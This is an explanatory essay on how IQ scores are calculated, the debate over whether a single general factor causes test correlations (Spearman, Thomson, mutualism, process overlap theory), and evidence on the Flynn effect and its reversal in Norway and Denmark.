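# Rising and Falling IQ Scores: Is Intelligence One Quantity That Can Be Improved?

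## What an IQ score measures, and three meanings of "one quantity"

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score for how well a person does on a set of mental tasks compared with other people of the same age. Average performance on IQ tests rose through most of the twentieth century, by about three points a decade on broad tests, and has since stalled or fallen in several countries. Psychologists call the rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who showed in the 1980s that it had happened in many industrial countries.

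The rise produces odd results when one generation is scored by another's standards. Testers have usually taken an IQ under 70 as a sign of intellectual disability. Neisser (1997), in *Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests*, calculated that the American children of 1932 would have averaged about 80 by 1997 standards, with nearly a quarter in the "deficient" range. Flynn, in *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, estimates an average between 50 and 70 for the Americans of 1900. Flynn does not believe that most people of that generation were disabled, and hardly anyone else does. Equally oddly, a quarter of the children of 1997 would count as "very superior" by 1932 standards.

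So something about these scores doesn't carry over from one generation to another. To understand what, it helps to know how testers calculate a score and what people mean when they call intelligence one quantity, since they mean at least three different things. The meaning also matters outside psychology, because some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) describe a system repeatedly raising its own intelligence, as if intelligence were a single thing with a level.

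### From right answers to a score

American psychologists have used the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) since the late 1940s. For most of that time it had ten tasks, or subtests. Flynn, in *What Is Intelligence?*, gives invented items in the style of the real ones. The child might have to name the continent Argentina is on (Information), work out how much seven toys cost if four cost six dollars (Arithmetic), or say how dogs and rabbits are alike (Similarities). In Block Design, the child copies a two-colour pattern with blocks. Another well-known test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, has only one type of problem, in which the test-taker sees a pattern of shapes with a piece missing and has to work out the rule and fill the gap.

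The examiner adds up the points, and the total is the raw score. On its own it means little, since 60 points may be excellent on a hard test and poor on an easy one. The publisher therefore gives the test to a large sample of people beforehand and records how each age group does. These records are the norms. By convention the average for an age group becomes 100, and one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) becomes 15 points. In outline:

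IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average for that age) ÷ (standard deviation for that age)

About two-thirds of people then fall between 85 and 115. Real raw scores are lopsided, so publishers use a slightly more elaborate version of the same idea. As Shalizi describes in *The Domestication of the Savage Mind*, they find where a raw score falls in the reference sample and read off the matching point on a bell curve.

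Suppose the ten-year-olds in the sample averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. A child with 60 points gets an IQ of 115. Thirty years later the publisher tests a new sample, and ten-year-olds now average 55. Another child who gives the same answers also scores 60 points, but gets an IQ of about 107. Because the publisher sets the average of each new sample to 100, the average IQ stays at about 100 in every generation, even if performance rises. One way to detect a rise is to give the same people an old and a new version of the test. David Wechsler did this when he revised his adult test, and his group averaged 103.8 on the new norms and 111.3 on the old ones, which were 25 years older.

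An IQ is a position in a ranking. Neisser points out that the average eight-year-old answers more questions correctly than the average seven-year-old, but both have an IQ of 100. An average child's abilities all improve over that year, while the child's IQ stays the same.

Flynn and Linda Gottfredson, a firm defender of general intelligence, disagreed about much else but agreed that an IQ score is not an absolute measure. Both took part in a 2007 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound. Gottfredson's *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (2007) points out that IQs are deviations from a group average, on a scale with no zero and no equal-sized units, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70. She hoped that reaction times, which are measured in milliseconds, might one day supply a true scale. Flynn dismissed reaction times but thought some subtests already came close to an absolute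 measure. His *Measuring Two Different Things* (2007) gives the example of vocabulary: someone who knows only 500 words cannot read a serious novel today and could not have read one in 1900. A full IQ score has no such fixed reference point, because the same total can come from a huge vocabulary or from a gift for three-dimensional puzzles.

An average IQ of 60 for the year 1900, by today's norms, is less strange than it sounds, because it means that people then would have answered far fewer of these particular questions correctly than people do now. Flynn argues that the mark of disability is an inability to cope with everyday life. People who score 70 relative to their own generation may well have that difficulty, but the same score relative to their great-grandchildren's generation doesn't guarantee it. The raw gains are still real, and we still have to explain what they are gains in.

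### The positive manifold and the general factor

An IQ score combines points for vocabulary and block patterns, even though the two tasks seem unrelated. The justification is that people who do better on one mental test tend to do better on nearly all the others, a pattern the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Psychologists call it the positive manifold. They measure it with correlations, which run from −1 through 0 (knowing one score doesn't help you guess the other) to +1 (the two scores line up perfectly).

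Here is an invented example with four subtests. Digit span means repeating back a list of numbers.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Matrices | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Arithmetic | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matrices | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Digit span | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 |
| *Loading on the first component* | 0.755 | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.653 |

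Every correlation is positive. If we put all four subtests on the same scale, we can find the weighted total that separates people as much as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. The bottom row gives each subtest's loading, which is its correlation with this component. Squaring a loading gives the share of that subtest's variance (the differences between people on it) that the component accounts for. The shares are 57, 66, 60 and 43 per cent, which average 56.5 per cent. One number per person thus captures a bit more than half of the differences on the four tests.

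The general factor, which psychologists call *g*, is either this dimension or a close relative of it produced by factor analysis. Factor analysis sets aside whatever is peculiar to each subtest and summarises only what the subtests share, so its percentage is smaller. A subtest's g loading is its correlation with the general factor, and loadings tend to rise with complexity. For example, repeating digits in reverse order has a higher loading than repeating them in the order heard. Flynn compares this to cooking, where a talented cook outdoes an ordinary one by more on a soufflé than on scrambled eggs.

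In real human test batteries, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. UK Biobank, a large British health study, provides an example close to the invented table. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four of the study's tests, with correlations between about 0.30 and 0.41. The first component accounted for 55 per cent of the variance, and the general factor, in the stricter sense, accounted for 40 per cent. But *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank* used nine tests from the same project and found that the first component accounted for only 32 per cent. That paper also cites a figure of about 35 per cent from an earlier body of analyses.

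Some of that gap comes from the choice of tests. Reaction time and a card-matching memory game shared a tenth or less of their variance with the factor. Some comes from the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate at *r* with one another, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k* of the variance. With *r* at 0.35, that is 51 per cent for four tests and 42 per cent for nine. Four tests with no correlation at all would still give 25 per cent, so such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were used.

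The positive manifold has exceptions too. *g versus c* points out that published correlation tables often contain values near zero, and some negative ones. Even so, the general factor depends little on which tests are chosen. When the same people take two different batteries, each with a varied set of tests, their rankings on the two general factors are nearly the same; Krakauer cites correlations above 0.95.

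Some tests correlate with each other more closely than the general factor alone would predict, so there is a middle layer between the general factor and the individual tests. The standard scheme, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, has three levels: the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory, processing speed and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Two of the broad abilities matter most for what follows. Fluid ability is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, where prior learning is of little direct help, and is typically tested with matrices. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired, and is typically tested with vocabulary and general information. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, notes that nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this scheme. The people who build these tests therefore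 don't treat ability as one undivided thing, and they report several separate scores beneath the overall one.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls intelligence "one quantity" might mean any of the following.

- **The summary claim:** one number captures most of the differences in ability within some group.
- **The single-cause claim:** those differences come from one underlying capacity, which some people have more of than others.
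- **The joint-improvement claim:** raising one ability, or the capacity underneath, raises the rest.

The summary claim is descriptive, and it roughly holds for people. "Most" is generous for a share that ranges from a third to 60 per cent, but no other single number accounts for as much. IQ also predicts school grades and entry to the professions, as Flynn readily accepted. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric" g, the statistical regularity, from "psychological" g, a real capacity that would explain it. The single-cause claim is about psychological g.

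The fact that all the tests correlate positively does not show that one thing lies behind them. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist and behavioural geneticist, attacked that inference in *The Fundamental Intuition* (Cato Unbound, 2007). The tests would also all correlate positively if each drew on some mixture of two uncorrelated abilities and none rewarded having less of either.

Suppose four tests depend on the two abilities, A and B, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.2 and 0.8, and the rest of each score is specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is the product of their weights on A plus the product of their weights on B. For the first two tests that is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. The lowest correlation, between the first test and the last, is 0.32. Although the example includes no general ability, it produces a clear general factor. The first component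 accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, which is more than in the table above and at the top of the usual human range.

Shalizi makes the point mathematically. A theorem of linear algebra guarantees that any set of positively correlated measures has a general factor on which all of them load positively, so finding that factor adds nothing to finding the correlations. The empirical findings are that such large sets of positively correlated tests exist and that their scores correlate with things outside the tests.

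None of this shows that human abilities are like A and B, and a correlation table can't settle whether they are. Gottfredson bases her case for a real general capacity on other evidence, mainly that the general factor is heritable and correlates with many features of the brain. Turkheimer doesn't think this evidence settles the question, because narrower abilities are also related to genes and brains.

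### Comparing people and comparing periods

The joint-improvement claim is the one that matters to anyone who wants to raise intelligence, but it is also the one for which the correlations provide the least evidence. Flynn illustrates this with athletics. At any given time, people who sprint well also tend to do well at the high jump. Suppose that young people come to find sprinting romantic and the high jump dull, so they train only for sprinting. A generation later, sprint times are much better but high jump results haven't changed. The good sprinters of the new generation may still be its better jumpers. The correlations would then show a strong "athletic factor" in both generations, without revealing that only sprinting had improved.

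To calculate the correlation between two tests, a statistician takes each person's distance from the group average on both tests, multiplies the two distances, averages the products over everyone, and divides by the two standard deviations. If everyone gains ten points on one test, the average also rises by ten, so the distances and the correlation stay the same. Gottfredson made this point with height and weight. If everyone gained ten pounds, taller people would still be heavier to the same degree.

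She meant this as an objection to Flynn, who had written of "shattering" general intelligence. Her objection to that word is fair, because uneven gains do not make the general factor go away. But Flynn replied in Cato Unbound that he had never confused the two things, and that the arithmetic was his own point, since correlations at the start and end of a period don't show what changed in between. He seems right about that. Correlations can also shift while averages rise. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared Austrian test-takers from 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that scores rose while the positive manifold weakened.

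Flynn thought the confusion caused practical problems. In Cato Unbound's *Shattering Intelligence* (2007), he complained that American schools had been teaching children matrix problems since about 1990, hoping to improve their mathematics, because children who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Over the second half of the twentieth century, American scores on the WISC's arithmetic subtest had barely changed, while by his estimate scores on matrices had risen sharply. He concluded that the two skills have no functional connection.

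That is probably too strong. Flynn estimated the American figure for matrices from the trend in Similarities and from other countries' data. And arithmetic scores could have stayed flat because better abstract reasoning raised them while less practice lowered them; Neisser remarks that schoolchildren were spending less time on reading, writing and arithmetic than they used to. The trends do show that people can make a very large gain in one skill without a visible gain in another that correlates with it. Finding out whether training one skill helps the other requires training people and measuring both.

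Proof of a single cause would not show that the schools' plan works either. Flynn suspected that a better supply of blood or dopamine to the brain might make some people better at every mental task, much as a strong heart helps in every sport. If blood supply is the cause, improving it should improve performance on every task, but practising matrices would still improve only performance on matrices unless it also improved the blood supply.

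## Why mental test scores correlate, with or without a single underlying ability

The general factor is a statistic. Under the single-cause claim, it also reflects a real capacity that affects how well a person does on all the tests. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, quotes a 1950 passage in which the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. Such an index is a useful record of rising prices for bread and other goods, but it doesn't cause them to rise. Kovacs and Conway (2019) likewise treat IQ as an index of several specific abilities.

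Everyone in this dispute accepts the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, but they disagree about its cause. Charles Spearman proposed a common capacity. Thomson, and later two groups of psychologists, showed how the same correlations could arise without one.

### Spearman's common function

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, calculated the correlations among schoolchildren's standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical talent, and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. All were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between musical talent and telling tones apart. Classics had the highest correlations with the other measures, followed by French, English and mathematics, and this order stayed nearly the same whichever measure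 he compared them with.

Spearman called the pattern a hierarchy, and a single common factor would produce it. If the tests share only that factor, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings on it. A test with a higher loading then correlates more strongly with the other tests, and any two columns of the correlation table are proportional.

Spearman went further and claimed that the element common to ratings of intelligence was the same as the element common to tests of the senses. In a village school, ratings of the children's intelligence correlated with their sensory test results at only 0.38 on average. But the ratings correlated with one another at only 0.55, and the sensory tests at only 0.25, so each rating or test was a poor measure of whatever its group shared. Spearman corrected for this by dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives about 1, a perfect correlation.

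Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His wording allowed for more than one function, and he declined to discuss what the function was. By 1927 he was calling it mental energy.

### Thomson's overlapping samples

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that a hierarchy proves less than Spearman thought. The paper starts from an experiment in which someone throws a handful of dice and writes down the total, then rethrows half of them and writes down the new total for the whole handful. Over many such pairs of throws, the two totals correlate at 0.5. In general, the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two handfuls' sizes.

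The same arithmetic applies to mental tests. Suppose the mind has 100 small elements, people vary on each, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in another. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the elements it uses. If two tests each use 50 elements picked at random, they will share 25 on average, so the expected correlation is 25 ÷ √(50 × 50) = 0.5. The overlap varies by chance, but the correlation will usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

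Ten tests made in this way would correlate with one another at about 0.5, and their first principal component would account for 55 per cent of the variance, well within the range for real IQ tests. This would happen even though no general ability went into the tests and any given element has only a one in 1,024 chance of appearing in all ten.

Tests that use different shares of the pool also form a hierarchy. If two tests use fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the pool, their expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂), and each test's g loading is the square root of its fraction. A test that uses 80 of the 100 elements has a loading of 0.89, and one that uses 20 has a loading of 0.45.

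Thomson's 1916 demonstration used ten imaginary tests and 145 dice. Of the dice, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 towards several, but never more than five. He and his students threw them all 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and then applied Spearman's check for a general factor, which should give a value near 1 if there is one. It gave 1.04, and a stricter version gave 1.01. Spearman objected that Thomson had prearranged the overlaps. Thomson agreed, but his point was that Spearman's check couldn't distinguish such an arrangement from a general factor. He added that nobody should conclude from this that general ability was a fiction.

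He later replaced the arranged overlaps with random ones, as in the example of the 100 elements, and came to believe that the mind worked something like this. Tredoux argues that the random version only restates Spearman's theory, since a pool of elements that help with any test is general ability divided into parts. This is right statistically, because a person's total over the whole pool correlates with each test at exactly that test's g loading. But the difference between a pool and a single ability matters a lot to anyone hoping to raise intelligence. Two people can reach the same total with quite different elements, and improving some of the elements need not improve the rest.

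Other critics pointed to facts that are hard to explain by overlap alone. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks look alike. Brain damage sometimes removes one ability and spares others that usually go with it.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 a group in Amsterdam proposed that abilities correlate because each one helps the others develop. A better short-term memory, for example, helps a child work out better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

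d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ  (summing over every ability *j* other than *i*)

- *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, and d*x*ᵢ/d*t* is how fast it is growing.
- *a*ᵢ is its growth rate.
- *K*ᵢ is its limit, the level it would reach without help. Van der Maas and colleagues think of this mainly as a biological constraint.
- *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

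The first half of the equation describes an ability that grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at its limit. The second half adds the growth that comes from other abilities. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus what the others contribute.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and drew every limit independently. When they set all the *M*s to zero, the adult abilities didn't correlate. When they set them to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well. The simulated people differed in general level only because some happened to get a better set of limits. One might do well overall because of an excellent memory, another because of strong language ability, and a third because nothing was especially weak.

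Thomson's account predicts that test scores would not correlate if each test measured a single process, because tests correlate only when they share elements. Mutualism predicts that the scores would still correlate, because the processes themselves have become correlated. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that such tests seem impossible to make.

Mutualism is easier to reconcile with the effects of brain damage. A child may need short-term memory to learn a skill but not to use it once it is automatic, so later damage to memory can leave the skill intact. The theory also predicts that abilities will be nearly uncorrelated in infancy. A 2005 study offers some support, having found much weaker correlations in infants aged 7 and 12 months than are usual in older children. Scores in the first three years of life also barely predict scores at 18, but this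 doesn't favour mutualism over a common cause, because early scores were also poor predictors when van der Maas and colleagues simulated a common cause using the same growth curve.

### Executive processes as a bottleneck

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory, which builds on Thomson's theory and describes the overlapping elements in more detail. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) divide these elements into domain-specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and holding back an automatic response. Many different tests require executive processes, but no single process is necessary for every item on every test, so the theory does not include a general ability.

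In the formal model, a person has to pass every domain an item involves to solve it. The chance of passing a domain is e^*s* ÷ (1 + e^*s*), where *s* is the sum of the person's strengths on the relevant processes, each measured against the item's difficulty and weighted by how sharply the item separates strong people from weak ones. The chance of solving the item is the product of these chances. Within a domain, a strength can make up for a weakness. Someone at +1 on one spatial process and −1 on another, with equal weights, has an *s* of 0 and a 50 per cent chance of passing the spatial domain. But strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. If the same person has a 60 per cent chance of passing the executive domain, they will solve the item 30 per cent of the time, and perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 60 per cent.

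Weak executive processes therefore lower a person's scores on many tests at once. Tests from the same domain also share specific processes, which accounts for the middle layer of broad abilities that Thomson's version lacked. Kovacs and Conway simulated data from the model and found that a hierarchy with a general factor at the top fitted the data, although the simulation included no single underlying ability.

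The theory's weak point is its account of executive processes. Conway and colleagues admit that the original version did not explain how these processes work, and that researchers still disagree about how many there are. The standard laboratory tests of attention also measure differences between people poorly.

### The case for a common cause

Many psychologists still think a single capacity is the best explanation, and they have good evidence. General factors from different test batteries match closely, which would be surprising if the factor merely reflected which tests a publisher chose to include. An earlier study found the general factors of three batteries "completely correlated", and *Still just 1 g* (2008) got consistent results with five. Floyd (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child and Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, found strong correlations between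 the general factors of six tests for children and adolescents.

Kaufman (2012) extracted one general factor from cognitive tests and another from tests of school achievement, and the two correlated strongly, at 0.83 on average. Conway and colleagues, who don't believe in a general ability, accept that the general factor from cognitive tests also predicts job performance, income, health and longevity.

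But the rival models imply these results too. Suppose we make up two batteries of tests from Thomson's pool of 100 elements, with each test using a random half of the pool. Tests correlate at about 0.5, whether they come from the same battery or different ones. Spearman's own correction then gives 0.5 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1, so the two general factors are perfectly correlated even though there is no general ability. Splitting the mutualism model's simulated abilities into two batteries gives the same result. The rival models can also explain prediction, since schoolwork and jobs presumably draw on many of the same elements as the tests. Van der Maas and colleagues have no objection to using the general factor for prediction, provided nobody assumes that a single capacity lies behind it.

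Genetic findings are harder for mutualism to explain. Subtests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable, which means genetic differences account for more of the variation in their scores. In the simulations, this pattern appeared only when van der Maas and colleagues let the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. Correlations that small don't amount to a single capacity, but the researchers concede that adding any such correlation undermines the idea of the model.

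The common-cause account also has a gap, because nobody has found the cause. Researchers have tried reaction time, the speed of nerve signals and the brain's use of glucose, among other candidates. Several of these correlate with the general factor, but none is generally accepted as the cause. Brain size, for instance, correlates with intelligence at only about 0.4 in adults. The search may yet succeed, and van der Maas and colleagues say that a variable correlating perfectly with the general factor would be the best evidence against their model.

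*Measuring mental capacity* calls Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable", although they describe the brain very differently. Whether the correlations have a single cause is therefore still an open question. Evidence from changes in abilities may be more informative.

### What should improve, and by how much

| Account | Practice on one task | A better environment |
|---|---|---|
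| Common capacity | Improves that task alone, unless practice raises the capacity | Improves all tests in proportion to their g loadings, if it raises the capacity |
| Sampling | Improves tests that share the practised elements | Improves all tests in proportion to their g loadings if every element gains equally, otherwise only some tests |
| Mutualism | Improves that ability most and others a little, if its limit rises | Improves all linked abilities, most of all those it helps directly |
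| Process overlap | Improves tests in the same domain, or many tests if executive processes improve | Improves many tests if executive processes improve, otherwise only certain domains |

The original papers contain little about training, so most of these entries follow from the models but are not their authors' forecasts.

If a common capacity rises by half a standard deviation, a subtest with a loading of 0.8 should gain 0.4 standard deviations, and one with a loading of 0.4 should gain 0.2. If the gains aren't proportional to the loadings, something other than the capacity must have changed, whether or not the capacity did. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for American children tested between 1957 and 1999 and found that the gains were not strictly proportional to the loadings.

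But gains proportional to the tests' loadings wouldn't prove that a single capacity had risen. Suppose better nutrition improves every one of Thomson's 100 elements by a tenth of a standard deviation. The test that uses 80 elements gains 0.89 standard deviations and the test that uses 20 gains 0.45, exactly in proportion to their loadings.

Thomson's model can also predict substantial transfer between tasks. If practice strengthens all 50 elements behind one test equally, scores on a second test that shares 25 of them rise half as much, matching the correlation of 0.5 between the two tests. If practice only teaches a trick that works on the first test, scores on the second don't rise. Since Thomson never said what the elements were, his theory is compatible with either result. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of the general factor, thought the theory too vague to falsify directly.

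Under mutualism, improving one ability can raise the others much less than you would expect from their correlations. In the simulation with 16 abilities, the correlations are about 0.5. Solving the equation shows that if one ability's limit rises by one unit, that ability ends up 1.14 units higher and each of the others only 0.19, a sixth as much. If practice raises an ability without changing its limit or its links to the others, the gain fades, because final levels don't depend on starting levels.

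A high g loading also doesn't show which ability to train. Van der Maas and colleagues ran one simulation in which one process strongly helped all the others, and another in which the others strongly helped it. That process had the highest g loading in both simulations, but improving it would help the others much more in the first. They warn that training working memory or processing speed may not raise general intelligence, even though both correlate highly with it.

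A broad improvement has a much larger effect in this model. If all 16 limits rise by one unit, every ability rises by four units, because each gain raises the other abilities. Stronger links increase the effect, and once each link reaches one-fifteenth, about 0.067, the abilities never level off. Van der Maas and colleagues regard unlimited growth as unrealistic for people and choose values that avoid it.

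In process overlap theory, the effect of training depends on which part of the task improves. Suppose a person has a 60 per cent chance of passing the executive part of an item and a 50 per cent chance of passing the spatial part, and so a 30 per cent chance of passing the item. Spatial training that raises the chance of passing the spatial part to 90 per cent lifts their success on the item to 54 per cent, but does nothing for verbal items. Raising the chance of passing the executive part to 90 per cent instead lifts success on the spatial item only to 45 per cent, but also helps with any verbal item that has a similar executive part. Training executive processes could therefore improve scores on many tests, if the processes themselves can be trained and not just performance on the tasks psychologists use to measure them.

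## How far scores rose, and where they have fallen

Any explanation of why mental tests correlate must also fit how scores have changed over time. Average IQ scores rose by nearly 30 points in the century after 1909, and since the 1990s they have fallen by a few points in some countries. Researchers detect such changes in two ways.

One way to measure the rise is to give the same people an old and a new version of a test, as Wechsler did. The group needn't be typical, because each person takes both versions, but the two norm samples must be typical of their time. If the publisher recruited unusually able people for the new norms, the group would score lower on the new version, and the rise would seem bigger than it was.

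The other way is to give an unchanged test to successive cohorts. Scottish researchers did this with 11-year-olds, testing 87,498 in 1932 and 70,805 in 1947. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* recounts that the Eugenics Society had pressed for the surveys, fearing that Scottish intelligence was falling because brighter people had fewer children. The average score had risen. Armies that test nearly every young man at call-up allow the same kind of comparison every year. This method doesn't depend on norms, but an item can get easier or harder for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as a word dropping out of everyday use.

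### A century of gains

Flynn used the first method in his 1984 paper. He gathered 73 studies of about 7,500 people aged 2 to 48 and calculated that white Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. The rate was roughly steady and similar at every age. His 1987 paper extended the finding to 14 countries, with the largest gains on Raven's matrices. Dutch conscripts, for instance, gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982.

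Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found similar rates. Trahan and colleagues (2014), in *The Flynn Effect*, combined 285 studies in which people had taken two tests normed at different times. The average gain was 2.3 points a decade, and 2.9 in comparisons of Wechsler and Stanford–Binet tests published since 1972. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, used a much wider range of data, with 271 samples from 31 countries and almost four million people. Scores on whole test batteries rose by 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, about two standard deviations in all.

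Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores rose about twice as fast on fluid tests (0.41 points a year) as on crystallised ones (0.21), which is odd because fluid tests are supposed to depend least on what people have learned.

| Fluid tests | Points a year | Crystallised tests | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 0.93 | 1912–1937 | 0.26 |
| 1935–1938 | 0.58 | 1937–1948 | 0.04 |
| 1938–1952 | 0.20 | 1948–1962 | 0.36 |
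| 1952–1985 | 0.43 | 1962–1987 | 0.30 |
| 1985–2013 | 0.22 | 1987–2011 | 0.04 |

Over these periods combined, scores rose by about 35 points on fluid tests and 20 on crystallised tests. Gains on crystallised tests nearly stopped in the late 1980s, and gains on fluid tests halved at about the same time, so the rise was slowing before researchers began to report falls. The dates are approximate, because the mix of countries and tests in the data changes over time, and about 30 per cent of the samples consisted of patients.

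The rate of gain also fell during the Second World War, from 0.72 points a year between the wars to 0.21, as measured by whole test batteries. Pietschnig and Voracek suspect hunger and stress were the cause but did not test this. In their data, scores rose more where economies grew faster, and more for adults than for children.

Scores rose in poorer countries too. *IQ on the Rise* compared children in Embu, a rural area of Kenya, in 1984 and 1998, and found clear gains, again largest on Raven's matrices. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports average gains of seven or eight points a decade in some countries.

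### Norway's rise and fall

The best evidence of a fall comes from Norway, where the army tested the great majority of young men and researchers can link their scores to family records. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied men born between 1962 and 1991. The average score rose from 99.5 for those born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. It was 99.7 for those born in 1991. These figures include only men born in Norway to two Norwegian-born parents, so lower-scoring immigrants can't have pulled the average down.

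A fall like this could occur because something in the environment is lowering boys' scores in all kinds of families. It could also occur because lower-scoring families make up a growing share of the population, even if boys in each kind of family are doing as well as ever. Some writers favour a genetic version of the second explanation, called dysgenic fertility, in which people with lower ability have more children and pass on the genes behind it. They think better schools and nutrition hid this decline for most of the twentieth century.

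Comparing brothers can help us tell these explanations apart. Suppose sons average 110 in half of all families and 90 in the other half, and both halves have the same number of sons. The overall average is 100. If the lower-scoring families start having three sons for every one in the higher-scoring families, the overall average drops to 95. But within each family, a boy born in 1985 would still do as well as his brother born in 1975, apart from any effect of birth order. If the environment were lowering everyone's scores, the younger brother would do worse. Genetic differences between brothers don't change this reasoning, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, regardless of birth order.

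Bratsberg and Rogeberg first measured the trend across families, using first-born sons only. Scores rose for those born up to 1975 and then fell. To measure the trend within families, they had to account for birth order, because later-born boys typically score a little lower than their older brothers. A plain comparison of brothers would therefore tend to show a decline in any period, but a real trend in scores also changes the size of the gap between them. Suppose two brothers born five years apart would differ by two points if scores in general were steady. The gap shrinks to one point if scores are rising by 0.2 points a year, and grows to about 3.7 if they are falling by 0.33 points a year. In Norway, the gap narrowed among boys born before 1975 and widened among those born later.

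Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explain that they measured the trend within families twice. The simpler analysis used all the available scores and allowed for birth order and each family's average. It showed a rise, a turn around 1975 and a fall, but the fall was substantially smaller than the one across families. The second analysis used families whose first two children were both boys, and made three further corrections:

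- **Regression to the mean.** A boy with a top score has usually had some luck that his brother didn't share, so the brother will tend to score above average but lower than him.
- **A changing birth-order gap.** The usual difference between older and younger brothers may itself change, for example if more younger sons start finishing school.
- **Missing scores.** Towards the end of the period more men had no score, and they tended to have low-scoring brothers. The raw averages therefore made the fall look smaller than it was.

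After these corrections, the trends within and across families closely matched. Scores rose by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them, then fell by 0.33 within and 0.34 across. This match depends on the corrections, which make a large difference. The raw average fell by only about 0.2 points a year between the 1975 and 1989 cohorts. But the simpler analysis also found that scores had risen and then fallen among brothers.

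A change in which families have children therefore can't be the main cause in Norway, and neither can anything else that brothers share, such as their parents' education. The comparison doesn't show what the cause is, but Bratsberg and Rogeberg list changes in schooling, media use, nutrition and health as possibilities, along with indirect effects of immigration on the native-born.

### The genetic explanation elsewhere

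Bratsberg and Rogeberg also checked whether lower-scoring men had more children, and found that in Norway higher-scoring men had more. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* reports a similar finding for Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967. But it also cites a systematic review which concluded that people with lower ability have more children in modern Western societies, and that this tendency grew stronger over the twentieth century. The pattern may well differ between countries. Where lower-scoring people do have more children, this could slowly lower average scores, but it couldn't explain why younger brothers started to do worse.

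*What Causes the Anti-Flynn Effect?* (2018) pooled data on falling scores from several countries and found that scores fell more where immigration was higher. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of brothers, because countries with high and low immigration differ in many other ways. Immigration also can't explain the fall among Norwegians with two Norwegian-born parents, unless it affected them indirectly. But the brother comparison covers only Norway. Immigrants' scores could affect the average in countries where many test-takers are recent immigrants.

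### Denmark and other countries

Danish conscripts' scores also rose and then fell. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports large gains from the 1950s to the 1980s, especially among low scorers, and a decline from the early 2000s. The psychologists Thomas Teasdale and David Owen connect this pattern with Danish schools' focus on weaker pupils. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, which covers Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, reports that scores rose from those born in the 1940s to those born in the 1980s, then levelled off or, in some cases, fell among those born in the 1990s. Finnish conscripts' scores rose between 1988 and 1997 and fell afterwards.

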